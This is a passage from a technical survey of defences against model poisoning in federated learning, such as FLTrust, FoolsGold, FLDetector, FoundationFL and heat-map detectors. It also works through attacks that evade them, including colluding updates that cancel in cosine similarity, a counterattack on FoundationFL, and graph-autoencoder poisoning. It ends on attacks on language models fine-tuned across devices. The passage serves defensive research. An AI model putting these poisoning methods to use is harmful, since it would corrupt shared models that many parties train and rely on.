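A server that looks at only one round of updates can compare them only with each other, and the attacks in the previous section exploit this. Many defences therefore give the server more to check against, such as a small dataset, a record of each client's past updates, or a few clients it knows to be honest. Others shorten, group or add to the updates before combining them. Researchers have tested these defences mostly in simulations, and often only against attacks designed for other aggregation rules.

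### A reference update from trusted data

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server holds a small clean dataset and trains on it every round, as if it were a client. This gives it a reference update $V_0$. It then gives each client a trust score $t_i$, the cosine similarity between the client's update and $V_0$, and sets negative scores to zero. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The server also rescales each update to the length of $V_0$ before averaging:

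$$t_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\langle V_i, V_0\rangle}{\|V_i\|\,\|V_0\|}\right), \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|V_0\|}{\|V_i\|}\,V_i$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (1.6, −1.2), and a malicious one sends (−50, 0). Both honest updates have a cosine of 0.8 with the server's. The malicious update has a cosine of −1, so its score is zero. After rescaling, the honest updates are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and the result is (0.8, 0). The plain average of the three original updates would have been about (−15.9, −0.2).

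Every update that counts points at least partly in the direction of $V_0$, so the combined update does too. This prevents an attacker from reversing the server's step, as long as $V_0$ points roughly the right way, but the attacker can still push the step sideways. If the malicious client sends (60, 80) instead, its cosine is 0.6, and the result becomes about (0.75, 0.22). The second weight now changes, even though the honest clients' updates to it cancelled out.

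Honest clients don't have to be a majority, because the server compares each client's update with its own rather than with other clients' updates. *FLTrust* reported that fewer than 100 trusted examples were enough to withstand adaptive attacks by 40% to 60% of clients.

But the trusted data must resemble the clients' data. If the server's images contain no bicycles, an honest update that mostly concerns bicycles may be almost at right angles to $V_0$ and receive little weight. A hospital consortium could perhaps agree on a shared reference set, but an operator training a model on users' phones often doesn't know what their data look like, and collecting samples would defeat the purpose of keeping data on the devices.

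### Ranking clients by their loss

A server with trusted data can also test each client's model directly. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server computes each model's loss (its average error) on the trusted data. It then uses 2-means clustering, starting from the lowest and highest losses, to split the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages the models in the low-loss group. The method doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious.

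A short argument shows why one honest client can be enough. Let $F(w)$ be a model's true average loss and $F_S(w)$ its loss on the server's data, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If the server keeps only the model $\hat w$ with the lowest $F_S$, then

$$F(\hat w) \;\leq\; F_S(\hat w) + \delta \;\leq\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} F_S(w_i) + \delta \;\leq\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} F(w_i) + 2\delta$$

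where $H$ is the set of honest clients and $w_i$ is client $i$'s model. The middle step holds because the lowest loss of all can't exceed the honest average. Nothing the malicious clients send appears on the right. The argument covers a server that keeps one model, though, and the experiments averaged a whole group.

Those experiments used ten clients, five of which turned malicious in round 15 of 50. On MNIST with flipped labels, the new method's accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 49.8% for Multi-Krum and 36.7% for the plain average. On CIFAR-10, the new method and Multi-Krum both reached about 65% under all three attacks. The clients' data were similar throughout, and the malicious clients acted independently and did not adapt to the defence. The server also had a generous amount of trusted data. Judging by the paper's description of how it divided the test sets, the server held 4,000 to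 5,000 images, nearly as many as each client.

The design has two weaknesses. The server always forms two groups, so it discards some clients even when all of them are honest. This did almost no harm here, but the discarded clients would probably be those with unusual data. A well-made backdoor also barely raises the loss on clean data, so this test is unlikely to detect it.

### What can replace an honest majority

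A server that sees only the clients' updates can't tell a malicious majority from an honest one, so it has to assume that most clients are honest. It can avoid this assumption if it has trusted data or already knows that a few clients are honest.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted data to test clients' models. The server sends every client a few clean examples, called seed data, and each client adds many copies of them to its training data. An honestly trained model should then be confident about the seed examples, and a poisoned one less so. The test borrows from membership inference, a privacy attack that uses a model's confidence to guess whether an example was in its training data.

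Before training starts, the server builds 100 models of its own on the seed data. It trains some honestly, corrupts others with known attacks, and picks one honest model as a reference. It then measures how far each model's confidence scores differ from the reference's, both on average over all classes and for the correct class alone. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, learns to separate honest from corrupted models using these two numbers. During training, the server applies this classifier to each client's model. If the classifier rejects every model in a round, the server keeps the model whose scores are closest to the reference's.

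In the main experiment, 27 of 30 clients were malicious and used seven kinds of attack at once. The table gives accuracy in per cent when clients' data differed greatly ($\alpha = 0.01$). Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and GTSRB contains pictures of traffic signs. Loss-based rejection is an older rule that discards the updates with the worst effect on the loss on clean data.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB |
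|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attackers | 97.3 | 85.9 | 99.2 |
| FedGuard | 92.9 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Loss-based rejection | 9.6 | 9.8 | 86.7 |
| Median | 64.0 | 56.1 | 0.3 |
| FLTrust | 27.4 | 46.6 | 0.3 |

The median scored 64% on MNIST, although no guarantee covers it when 90% of the values are malicious. It should have failed completely if the attackers had all pushed in the same direction. The seven attacks were unrelated and partly cancelled out, so the test was less severe than 90% sounds. The comparison also disadvantaged FLTrust, which received the same amount of clean data as FedGuard. This seed set was 0.01% of the dataset, or about seven MNIST images, which is too few to include every digit.

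FedGuard's detector learned from simulated versions of known attacks, and Jiang and colleagues tested no adaptive attack. Malicious clients also receive the seed data, so an adaptive attacker could train on it faithfully while poisoning everything else, and try to keep its confidence on the seed images high. FedGuard also adds work on the device. With 100 copies of seven images, a client trains on 700 extra examples per pass, equal to about a third of the 2,000 MNIST images it would hold on average.

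Even if the server has no clean data, the network's operator may know that some clients are honest, such as cameras it installed itself. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume at least two known honest clients. The attackers they consider decide in each round whether to poison the model or behave honestly, so the malicious share of clients can jump from none to most. This defeats rules that always remove a fixed number of updates.

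EnCAgg reduces each update to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates vary most. It then runs DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points closer together than a radius $\varepsilon$ and leaves isolated points unassigned. The server sets $\varepsilon$ each round from the distances between the known honest clients' updates, so $\varepsilon$ grows or shrinks with how much those updates differ. The server keeps the cluster that contains the two honest updates whose distance set $\varepsilon$. If they fall outside every cluster, it normally keeps the nearest cluster.

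Attackers could exploit the linking by sending a chain of updates, each within $\varepsilon$ of the next, that leads from the honest cluster to a harmful update. The server therefore also drops any update in the cluster that lies more than $\gamma\varepsilon$ from every known honest client's update, where $\gamma$ is a preset multiplier.

Clustering may leave the updates of honest clients with rare data as isolated points. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. These can connect nearby honest updates to the cluster in a second round of clustering. The server then discards the artificial points and averages only real updates.

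According to Zhang and colleagues, EnCAgg beat the other defences at both low and high shares of malicious participants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news recommendation dataset. The attackers in their tests don't know the aggregation rule. An attacker who does could exploit the two-number summary, because an update can look ordinary in the two directions where updates vary most and still do harm in the others. The paper's bound on the squared distance between an accepted malicious update and an honest one contains the term $2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the variance along the second direction. This term can be very large for a model with a million weights.

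### Clients that are too much alike

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, which takes the opposite view from Krum and treats close agreement as suspicious. Fake clients under one attacker share a goal, so their updates should resemble one another more than those of honest clients with different data. The server adds up everything each client has sent so far into a history $H_i$. In its basic form, before some further adjustments, the client's weight is

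$$a_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

FoolsGold gives clients with identical histories a weight of zero, even if there are 900 of them and only 100 honest clients. It therefore doesn't need an honest majority, as long as honest clients differ from one another. This makes heterogeneity, usually a drawback, useful. Two honest cameras that overlook the same junction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, would each keep only a tenth of their weight.

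A lone attacker keeps its weight because its update doesn't resemble any other client's. Colluding clients can also make their updates look dissimilar. If one sends $p + u$ and another sends $p - u$, where $p$ is the harmful component and $u$ is perpendicular to $p$ and equally long, their cosine similarity is 0, but the updates add up to $2p$.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, re-tested FoolsGold on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Without an attack, FoolsGold misclassified 9% of the digits and the plain average misclassified 5%. Under the Fang attack on the trimmed mean, the error rates were 37% and 32%.

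### Comparing a client with its own past

A client's gradient shouldn't change arbitrarily from one round to the next. If its data stay the same, the change depends on how far the model has moved and on the curvature of the client's loss. *FLDetector* (2022) uses this to predict each update:

$$\hat V_i^{\,t} = V_i^{\,t-1} + \hat{\mathcal H}_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $\hat{\mathcal H}_t$ is an estimate of the curvature from earlier rounds. Suppose a client's last gradient for one weight was 1.0, the weight has since fallen by 0.3 and the curvature is 2. The prediction is 0.4. An honest client might send 0.45, and a malicious one that now sends −1.0 misses the prediction by 1.4. The server averages these gaps over recent rounds into a suspicion score, looks for a separate group of clients with high scores, and removes it.

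An attacker that changes its updates erratically will stand out to FLDetector. But late in training the model barely changes, so FLDetector predicts an update almost the same as the client's last one, and a client that sends the same harmful update every round is easy to predict. A client that trains normally on mislabelled data may also be as consistent as an honest one. Like every method that relies on history, FLDetector needs clients that take part in more than one round.

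Reputation scores are a simpler way to remember. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, designed one for 5G and edge networks. The server takes the geometric median of the clients' models as a reference and measures each client's distance $D_i$ from it. Each client then gets a score for the round:

$$\phi_i = \begin{cases} 1 & D_i \leq T_{\text{low}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{T_{\text{high}} - D_i}{T_{\text{high}} - T_{\text{low}}} & T_{\text{low}} < D_i < T_{\text{high}} \\[4pt] 0 & D_i \geq T_{\text{high}} \end{cases}$$

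The client's reputation is a running average of these scores, $r_i \leftarrow \rho\, r_i + (1-\rho)\,\phi_i$, where a larger $\rho$ gives past scores more weight. The server weights the client's update by $r_i \phi_i$ when averaging, so the client needs both a good record and an acceptable update this round to have much influence.

Sheikhi and colleagues recorded traffic on a private 5G test network and simulated ten clients that trained a logistic regression model to distinguish network attacks from normal traffic. With 70% of clients malicious, the method reached an accuracy of 98.66%, compared with 96.15% for Bulyan, 74.02% for FLTrust, 71.24% for the median and 23.73% for Krum. Removing reputations lowered the method's accuracy to 84.77%. Keeping reputations but removing the current round's score from the weights lowered it to 78.52%, a drop they attribute to damage in the early rounds,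 before bad reputations had formed.

Accuracy depended heavily on the thresholds. With $T_{\text{low}} = 3$, it was 98.66% for $T_{\text{high}} = 7$, 94.57% for 10 and 72.60% for 20. The paper attributes the drop to higher settings excluding too many honest clients, but by its own formula a higher $T_{\text{high}}$ excludes fewer clients, so the drop more likely comes from letting malicious ones in.

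There are other reasons for caution. The paper claims over three million records, but its summary table lists 1.95 million and its breakdown by type of traffic adds up to about 121,000. It says all its improvements are statistically significant, but six of the nine p-values it prints are above 0.05. On a second, public dataset, it reports 96.60% accuracy, against 86.75% for the geometric median. Accuracy is a poor measure there, because the model that scored 86.75% caught fewer than 1% of the attacks.

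It is also unclear why the method should work when most clients are malicious. If seven of ten clients are malicious and send the same update, the geometric median is that update. They would then get the highest score, and honest clients far from the median would get zero. The malicious clients in these experiments used various attacks, including flipped labels, noise and reversed updates, so they probably didn't form a single cluster. Bulyan's guarantee covers only one malicious client in ten, so its 96.15% result also suggests that the attackers were easy to spot.

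Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge but did not test an "on-off" attack, in which a client behaves well to earn trust before attacking. Suppose a client alternates between honest updates, which score 1, and harmful ones, which score 0.5. If the server discounts old scores slowly, the client's reputation settles near 0.75, and its harmful updates get a weight of about 0.38. The updates of a client that attacked every round would get a weight of only 0.25. A client whose harmful updates stay within $T_{\text{low}}$ loses no reputation.

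### Repairing a model after an attack

A server may identify malicious clients only after they have damaged the model. Removing them doesn't undo the damage, and retraining from the start without them requires every remaining client to repeat all its work. In *FedRecover* (2022), the server uses its records to do most of that work instead.

During the original training, the server stores every shared model and every client's update. It later starts again from the initial model without the malicious clients. The new run soon departs from the old one, so the stored updates no longer fit exactly. The server corrects each of them with the same kind of formula that FLDetector uses, but the two models it compares are the recovered one and the original one from the same round:

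$$\hat V_i^{\,t} = V_i^{\,t} + \hat{\mathcal H}_i^{\,t}\,(\hat w_t - w_t)$$

Here $\hat w_t$ is the recovered model. The estimates drift, so the server still asks the clients for exact updates in some rounds.

FedRecover works only as well as the detection before it, because any malicious client the server missed also takes part in the recovery. It also needs a lot of storage. At four bytes per weight, an update for the 1.66-million-weight network mentioned earlier is about 6.6 MB, so 100 clients and 2,000 rounds would fill 1.3 terabytes. An edge server may not have that much space, although a data centre would. Because the server keeps individual updates throughout training, a break-in would also expose far more about clients' data than if the server discarded them after each round.

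### Clipping and grouping

Norm clipping puts a cap $C$ on the length of each update. The server shortens longer updates without changing their direction and leaves the rest alone:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

Clipping the length of each update requires no history, trusted data or comparison between clients. Centred clipping, described earlier, measures length from a previous update instead of from zero. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping and a little added noise mitigated backdoors without lowering overall accuracy.

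Clipping limits how far each malicious client can move the model per round but doesn't identify which clients are malicious. If 20 of 100 clients send updates of the maximum length $C$ in the same direction, they move the average by $0.2C$ per round, and by $10C$ in 50 rounds if honest updates don't counteract them. Lowering $C$ weakens the attack, but it also shortens honest updates and slows training. Updates that plant edge-case backdoors, described earlier, can stay within the limit.

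*FLAME* (2022) clusters updates by direction and keeps only a cluster that contains more than half of them. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, so the cap adjusts from round to round, and adds noise to the combined model to remove what is left of a backdoor. Clustering filters out updates that point in an odd direction, even short ones, and clipping limits long updates that get past the clustering because their direction looks normal.

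FLAME relies on most clients being honest and sending updates that point in roughly the same direction. A malicious majority can form the largest cluster, and honest clients with rare data may fall outside the largest cluster. In the 2025 re-test on MNIST, FLAME's error rate was 7% or 8% under most attacks, but 17% under the Fang attack designed against the trimmed mean.

### Updates that the server adds itself

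The re-test was part of an argument for improving old rules instead of inventing new ones. Minghong Fang, the first author, had also led the work on the Fang attack. In FoundationFL, the method Fang and colleagues propose, the server adds its own updates to those it receives and then applies the ordinary trimmed mean or median to the whole set.

These "synthetic" updates are copies of one client's update. For every weight, the server notes the largest and smallest values that any client sent, which gives two extreme vectors, $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$. It scores each client by its distance to the nearer one:

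$$s_i = \min\big(\|V_i - V_{\max}\|,\; \|V_i - V_{\min}\|\big)$$

The server picks the client with the highest score, which is the one furthest from both extremes, and adds copies of its update to the set. By default, it adds half as many copies as there are clients. The copies make the set more uniform, which should limit what an attacker can do. Under the Fang attack on MNIST, they reduced the average variance of the updates from 3.39 to 0.41.

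The table shows the percentage of MNIST digits misclassified when 20 of 100 clients were malicious. The last column gives the success rate of a backdoor attack in which the attacker enlarged the malicious updates.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Fang attack on trimmed mean | Min-Max | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 7 | 32 | 90 | 70 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 6 | 27 | 19 | 2 |
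| Median | 5 | 9 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| FoolsGold | 9 | 12 | 37 | 25 | 5 |
| FLAME | 7 | 8 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| FoundationFL, trimmed mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| FoundationFL, median | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

FoundationFL also did well on harder data. On CIFAR-10, the Fang attack raised the trimmed mean's error from 25% to 79%, but FoundationFL's only from 22% to 25%. On movement data from 30 smartphone users, each treated as one client, the error under attack was 26% for the trimmed mean and 8% for FoundationFL. On MNIST, FoundationFL's error stayed at or below 12% when 45% of clients were malicious. When 50% were malicious, one attack raised the error of FoundationFL with the trimmed mean to 64%.

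The defence's success depends on how the server makes the extra updates. When Fang and colleagues drew them at random from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the clients' updates, the error under the Fang attack was 91%, presumably because malicious clients influence both the mean and the spread. The error was also 91% under two of the attacks when the server applied the chosen update alone, without using a trimmed mean or median afterwards.

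The paper tested twelve attacks and calls two of them adaptive, but both come from *A Little Is Enough* and neither targets the choice of which update to copy. An attacker who knows the rule can target that choice the way two colluding clients in Blanchard and colleagues' work beat the rule of picking the most central update. With the same five honest values as before (0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2), one malicious client sends −10, which becomes the lower extreme. The other sends −4.4, which gets the highest score because it is halfway between −10 and 1.2. The server adds three copies of −4.4, and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end then returns about −1.7, instead of the 0.97 it would have returned without the copies.

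The same calculation works for 100 clients and any number of weights. One malicious client sends the extreme, 19 send the halfway point, and the server adds 50 copies of it. A trimmed mean that drops 20 values at each end still leaves 60 honest values and 50 malicious ones, which can be as large as the attacker likes. The median is more robust because the 70 malicious values out of 150 are still a minority, but the attack can shift it by about 1.5 standard deviations of the honest values, compared with 0.32 without the copies. The paper's convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the server makes the extra updates from its own clean data.

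## Feature-level defences and the attacks aimed at them

In the Min-Max attack, a malicious update can be as close to the honest updates as they are to one another and still make the model worse. The distance between two updates does not measure how each one affects the model's workings. Feature-level defences instead try to judge what a client's model has learned.

Researchers use "feature" for three things. It can mean a summary property of an update, such as the share of its values that are positive. It can mean a model's internal activations, the numbers its hidden layers produce when processing a test input. It can also mean the regions of an input, such as part of a photograph, that drive the model's output.

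### Summary properties of an update

In SignGuard, a defence from 2021, the server picks a random subset of the weights and calculates what share of each client's update values for those weights are positive, negative or zero. It clusters the clients by these shares and keeps the largest cluster. It also discards updates whose norm is much larger or smaller than the median, then averages the updates that pass both tests.

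Counting the positive and negative values in an update can expose the ALIE attack, which shifts every weight by a small amount. Suppose the average honest values for different weights follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each honest client's values scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. About half of the values in an honest update are then positive. With 20 malicious clients among 100, the malicious clients submit the honest averages lowered by 0.29, a small shift compared with the scatter. But their update has no scatter, so only about 7% of its values are positive.

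An attacker who knows about the test can instead push each weight down where its average is positive and up where its average is negative. About half of the malicious values are then positive again, and the attack opposes the true gradient more directly than before. Two variants of SignGuard also use each update's similarity or distance to a reference, which should make this attack harder.

DeepSight (2022) looks for backdoors. It relies on a likely difference in training data. An attacker who plants a backdoor trains heavily on examples with one target label, while most honest clients have a wider mix. The server can't see the data, but the model's output layer reveals something about them. This layer has one neuron per class. For neuron $i$, the server adds up the changes to its bias $b_i$ and its incoming weights $w_{ih}$, and then computes the neuron's share of the total:

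$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{ih}|, \qquad c_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

Suppose there are ten classes and an honest client changes all ten neurons equally, so each accounts for 0.1 of the total squared change. An attacker changes the target neuron six times as much as each of the others, so the target's share is 0.8 and the others have about 0.02 each. DeepSight counts the neurons whose share exceeds a set fraction of the largest share, here a tenth. The count is ten for the honest client and one for the attacker. DeepSight treats a client as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median.

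DeepSight also compares predictions. It feeds random inputs to each client's model and to the shared model, and for each class it averages the ratio of the two predicted probabilities. Clients with similar training data should change the predictions in similar ways. The inputs can be pure noise, so the server needs no real data. *Venomancer* (2024), a paper on a backdoor attack, tested DeepSight with three random seeds and 20,000 inputs per seed.

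The server then clusters the clients by their output-layer shares, their prediction ratios and the direction in which their output biases changed. It discards a whole cluster if at least a third of its members are suspicious, and clips the remaining updates. Judging whole clusters can catch an attacker whose own count looks normal but whose model resembles those of other attackers. It can also exclude honest clients with narrow data. For example, several roadside cameras that record almost only lorries would have low counts and similar predictions, so DeepSight could discard them all.

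### Activations on test inputs

FLARE, another defence from 2022, compares what happens inside the clients' models. The server runs each model on a small set of test inputs, called a probe set, and records the activations of the layer just before the output. Each client $i$ thus gives a cloud of points $R_i$, with one point per input. The server measures how much two clouds differ with the maximum mean discrepancy:

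$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(R_i, R_j) = \operatorname*{avg}_{a,a' \in R_i} k(a,a') + \operatorname*{avg}_{b,b' \in R_j} k(b,b') - 2 \operatorname*{avg}_{a \in R_i,\, b \in R_j} k(a,b)$$

Here $k$ is a similarity function that is large for nearby points. If the two clouds coincide, the averages cancel and the discrepancy is zero. Each client's model then counts as a vote for the half of the clients whose clouds are nearest to its own, and the server gives more weight to clients with more votes.

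Comparing clients' activations works in federated learning because all clients start the round from the same shared model. Networks trained separately can learn the same thing but store it in different neurons, which would make the comparison meaningless. The voting assumes an honest majority, since malicious clients with similar activations also vote for one another.

Other defences cluster clients after comparing their activations. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the server trains a reference model on public data, measures how each client's internal representations differ from the reference model's, and clusters the clients by these differences. *EmInspector* (2024) inspects internal representations in self-supervised learning, in which clients train on unlabelled data.

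These comparisons are harder when clients hold different data, because honest models then respond differently to the same probe. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) presents a defence for this case. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. An autoencoder tends to be less accurate at rebuilding inputs unlike those it was trained on. The server clusters clients by the errors in rebuilding their activation maps.

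Clustering can help where a single cut-off fails. Suppose most honest clients have an error of about 1, a few honest clients with unusual data have about 2, and attackers have about 5. A cut-off of 1.5 would remove the unusual clients along with the attackers, whereas clustering can show that the unusual clients form a separate group. The server must still decide which groups to trust. Ben Ghali and colleagues describe their method as the first to filter out both Byzantine and backdoor attackers when clients' data differ.

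### From a client's model to a heat map

A heat map shows which parts of an image pushed a model towards a given class. The usual method for making one is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Near the end of an image classifier, the last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image the network found some pattern, such as an edge or a wheel. Write $A^m(i,j)$ for the value of grid $m$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Y^{(c)}$ for the model's score for class $c$. For grids of $B \times H$ positions, Grad-CAM computes

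$$\alpha_m^{(c)} = \frac{1}{BH}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{H} \frac{\partial Y^{(c)}}{\partial A^m(i,j)}, \qquad L^{(c)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m^{(c)} A^m\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_m^{(c)}$ measures how much the score rises, on average, when grid $m$ becomes more active. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the heat map $L^{(c)}$ keeps only the regions that raise the score for the class. Suppose one grid has the value 4 in its top left corner and a weight of 0.5, and another has the value 2 in its bottom right corner and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right. ReLU changes the −2 to zero, so only the top left corner appears in the heat map.

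Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GradCAM-AE*, use these maps to find malicious clients. In each round, the server

1. picks a random image from its own test set and runs every client's model on it,
2. computes one heat map per client with the formula above,
3. trains an autoencoder on all the heat maps,
4. measures each client's reconstruction error $R_l$, the average absolute difference between the original map and the rebuilt one, and
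5. flags every client whose error exceeds the threshold $\delta = \bar R + \alpha\, s_R$,

where $\bar R$ is the mean error, $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\alpha$ is a constant that the operator sets. The server leaves flagged clients out of the average. Every third round, it also looks back and removes clients that it flagged in at least two of the last three rounds, so that one odd heat map does not decide the matter.

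The autoencoder trains on both honest and malicious heat maps, because the server can't tell them apart beforehand. The method therefore relies on malicious maps being too few or too varied for the autoencoder to learn them well. If half of the clients sent models that produced the same strange heat map, the autoencoder would learn to rebuild that map too.

The threshold also limits how many clients the server can flag in a round. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ of the clients can have errors more than $\alpha$ standard deviations above the mean, however the errors are distributed. With $\alpha = 2$, the limit is 20% of clients. To catch eight attackers among 20 clients in one round, $\alpha$ must be below about 1.22. At that value, if nobody attacks and the errors follow a normal distribution, the server flags about 11% of honest clients in each round. Voting over three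 rounds would cut that to about 3% if the false alarms were independent, but an honest client with unusual data would probably trigger them repeatedly.

### How well heat maps detected attackers

Zheng and colleagues tested GradCAM-AE for 100 rounds with 18 honest and two malicious clients. The malicious clients saw honest clients' models and sent models close to the shared one. The table gives each defence's recall (the percentage of malicious updates that it flagged) and precision (the percentage of flagged updates that were malicious) on the neural network ResNet-18. GradCAM-Krum applies Krum to the heat maps instead of using an autoencoder, and FAA-DL separates raw updates with a support vector machine.

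| Defence | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, differing data | Traffic signs, similar data | Traffic signs, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 4.5 / 9 | 8.5 / 8.5 | 4.5 / 9 | 4.5 / 8 |
| FAA-DL | 61 / 9.8 | 55 / 10.9 | 68.5 / 9.2 | 43 / 9.3 |
| GradCAM-Krum | 100 / 100 | 62.5 / 62.5 | 62.5 / 62.5 | 55 / 55 |
| GradCAM-AE | 100 / 100 | 100 / 94.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.0 |

Flagging clients at random would give a precision of 10%, so neither Multi-Krum nor FAA-DL did noticeably better than chance. Multi-Krum classified 86% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10 with similar data, but calling every client honest would be correct for 90%.

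Using the heat maps, GradCAM-AE also flagged all the malicious updates from the Fang attack and 98.5% of those from MPAF, both described earlier. Its recall was 95.5% when the attacker altered a fifth of the weights and 100% when the attacker altered half or more.

The shared model was less accurate when clients' data differed more. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86% with the Dirichlet parameter at 0.9, 83% at 0.5 and only 60% at 0.1, where clients differ most. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.1 to poor detection, but some of it may come from the very uneven data, which lower accuracy even without an attack. Dividing the same data among 100 clients instead of 20 lowered accuracy from 83% to 80%.

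GradCAM-AE's accuracy was also about 70 percentage points higher than FLTrust's. The gap is surprisingly large for two attackers among 20 clients, since FLTrust lost only 8.8 points to the XFED attack on CIFAR-10. The attacks and set-ups differ, but the comparison is a reason to wait for other groups' results before ranking the two defences.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over a whole grid, so positive and negative gradients can cancel. If a grid has a gradient of 1 at one position and −1 at another, its weight is zero and it disappears from the heat map. If the weighted sum is negative everywhere, the whole map is blank. An honest client can therefore produce an empty map and look abnormal.

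LayerCAM avoids the averaging by giving each position its own weight:

$$L^{(c)}(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^{(c)}}{\partial A^m(i,j)}\Big)\, A^m(i,j)\Big)$$

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, combined LayerCAM with an autoencoder and tested it with 21 honest and three malicious clients. On CIFAR-100, honest clients' Grad-CAM maps faded as training went on. Grad-CAM with an autoencoder still caught every attacker, but it wrongly flagged 1.6% of honest updates when clients' data were similar and 1.0% when they differed. LayerCAM with an autoencoder made no mistakes in any setting for which the paper gives detection rates, so it improved on Grad-CAM only by removing false alarms. The autoencoder seems to matter more than the choice of map, because LayerCAM with Krum caught 64% of malicious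 updates on CIFAR-100 with similar data and 34% with differing data.

*Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks*, a poster by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), presents FedCAMAE, which combines LayerCAM with an autoencoder, as the longer LayerCAM paper does. The poster also has the same two networks, two datasets and published code as that paper, so its good results are not separate confirmation. The Grad-CAM version likewise goes back to a conference paper by the same group, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning Using Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2024).

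### Attacks that imitate the correlations between updates

Honest updates tend to share correlations between weights, as well as a similar size and rough direction. Suppose three honest clients send (1.0, 2.0), (1.1, 2.2) and (0.9, 1.8) for two weights, so that the second value is always twice the first. A malicious client that sends (0.9, 2.2) stays within the honest range for each weight but breaks this pattern, so a server that checks correlations could detect it. A client that sends (0.8, 1.6) keeps the pattern and still pulls both weights down.

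Graph autoencoder attacks learn such patterns automatically. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (2024) describes one. The paper shares several authors with GradCAM-AE, and they later built the heat-map defences with this attack in mind. A graph here is a set of points joined by links that record how strongly the points are related. A graph autoencoder compresses the graph into a short code and rebuilds the links from that code.

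The attacker first overhears honest clients' updates and works out how they correlate. It then trains the graph autoencoder to produce a slightly altered version of these correlations, chosen to do harm. Finally, it combines the altered correlations with the remaining information in the overheard updates to obtain a complete malicious model. As Zheng and colleagues formulate the problem in *GradCAM-AE*, the attacker looks for the malicious model $w_{\text{mal}}$ that solves

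$$\max_{w_{\text{mal}}} F(w_{t+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w_{\text{mal}} - w_{t+1}\| \leq r$$

where $F$ is the average loss on clients' data, $w_{t+1}$ is the next shared model and $r$ is a distance small enough to avoid suspicion.

The distance limit is meant to defeat Krum, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and other rules that look for outlying values. Keeping the correlations also makes the malicious model harder to distinguish by similarity, so Zheng and colleagues expect it to get past FLTrust. The attacker needs no training data, because the overheard updates contain information about the honest clients' data. A hijacked device with no camera could therefore attack a network of cameras.

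In exchange, the attacker has to observe a great deal. In the threat model of *GradCAM-AE*, the attacker knows the network's architecture and the aggregation rule, receives the shared model each round, and eavesdrops on some or all of the honest updates as clients upload them. It must also compute and send its own update within the same round. Ordinary encryption between the devices and the server would stop the eavesdropping. The attacker could instead use the updates its own clients would have sent honestly, as in ALIE, but those clients would then need training data, and the attack would lose its main advantage.

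When clients exchange models directly, without a central server, a malicious client already receives its neighbours' models, so it has less need to eavesdrop. *ViCAM-DFL* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the heat-map defence to such networks.

### Language models fine-tuned across edge devices

In work on language models published in October 2026, Li and colleagues extended feature-level defence from images to text. Some of these researchers had already designed graph-based attacks on language models that many devices fine-tune together. Such devices usually train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and learns a small correction to each of its weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = \frac{a}{q} BA$, where $q$ is the rank and $a$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, a client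 trains and sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

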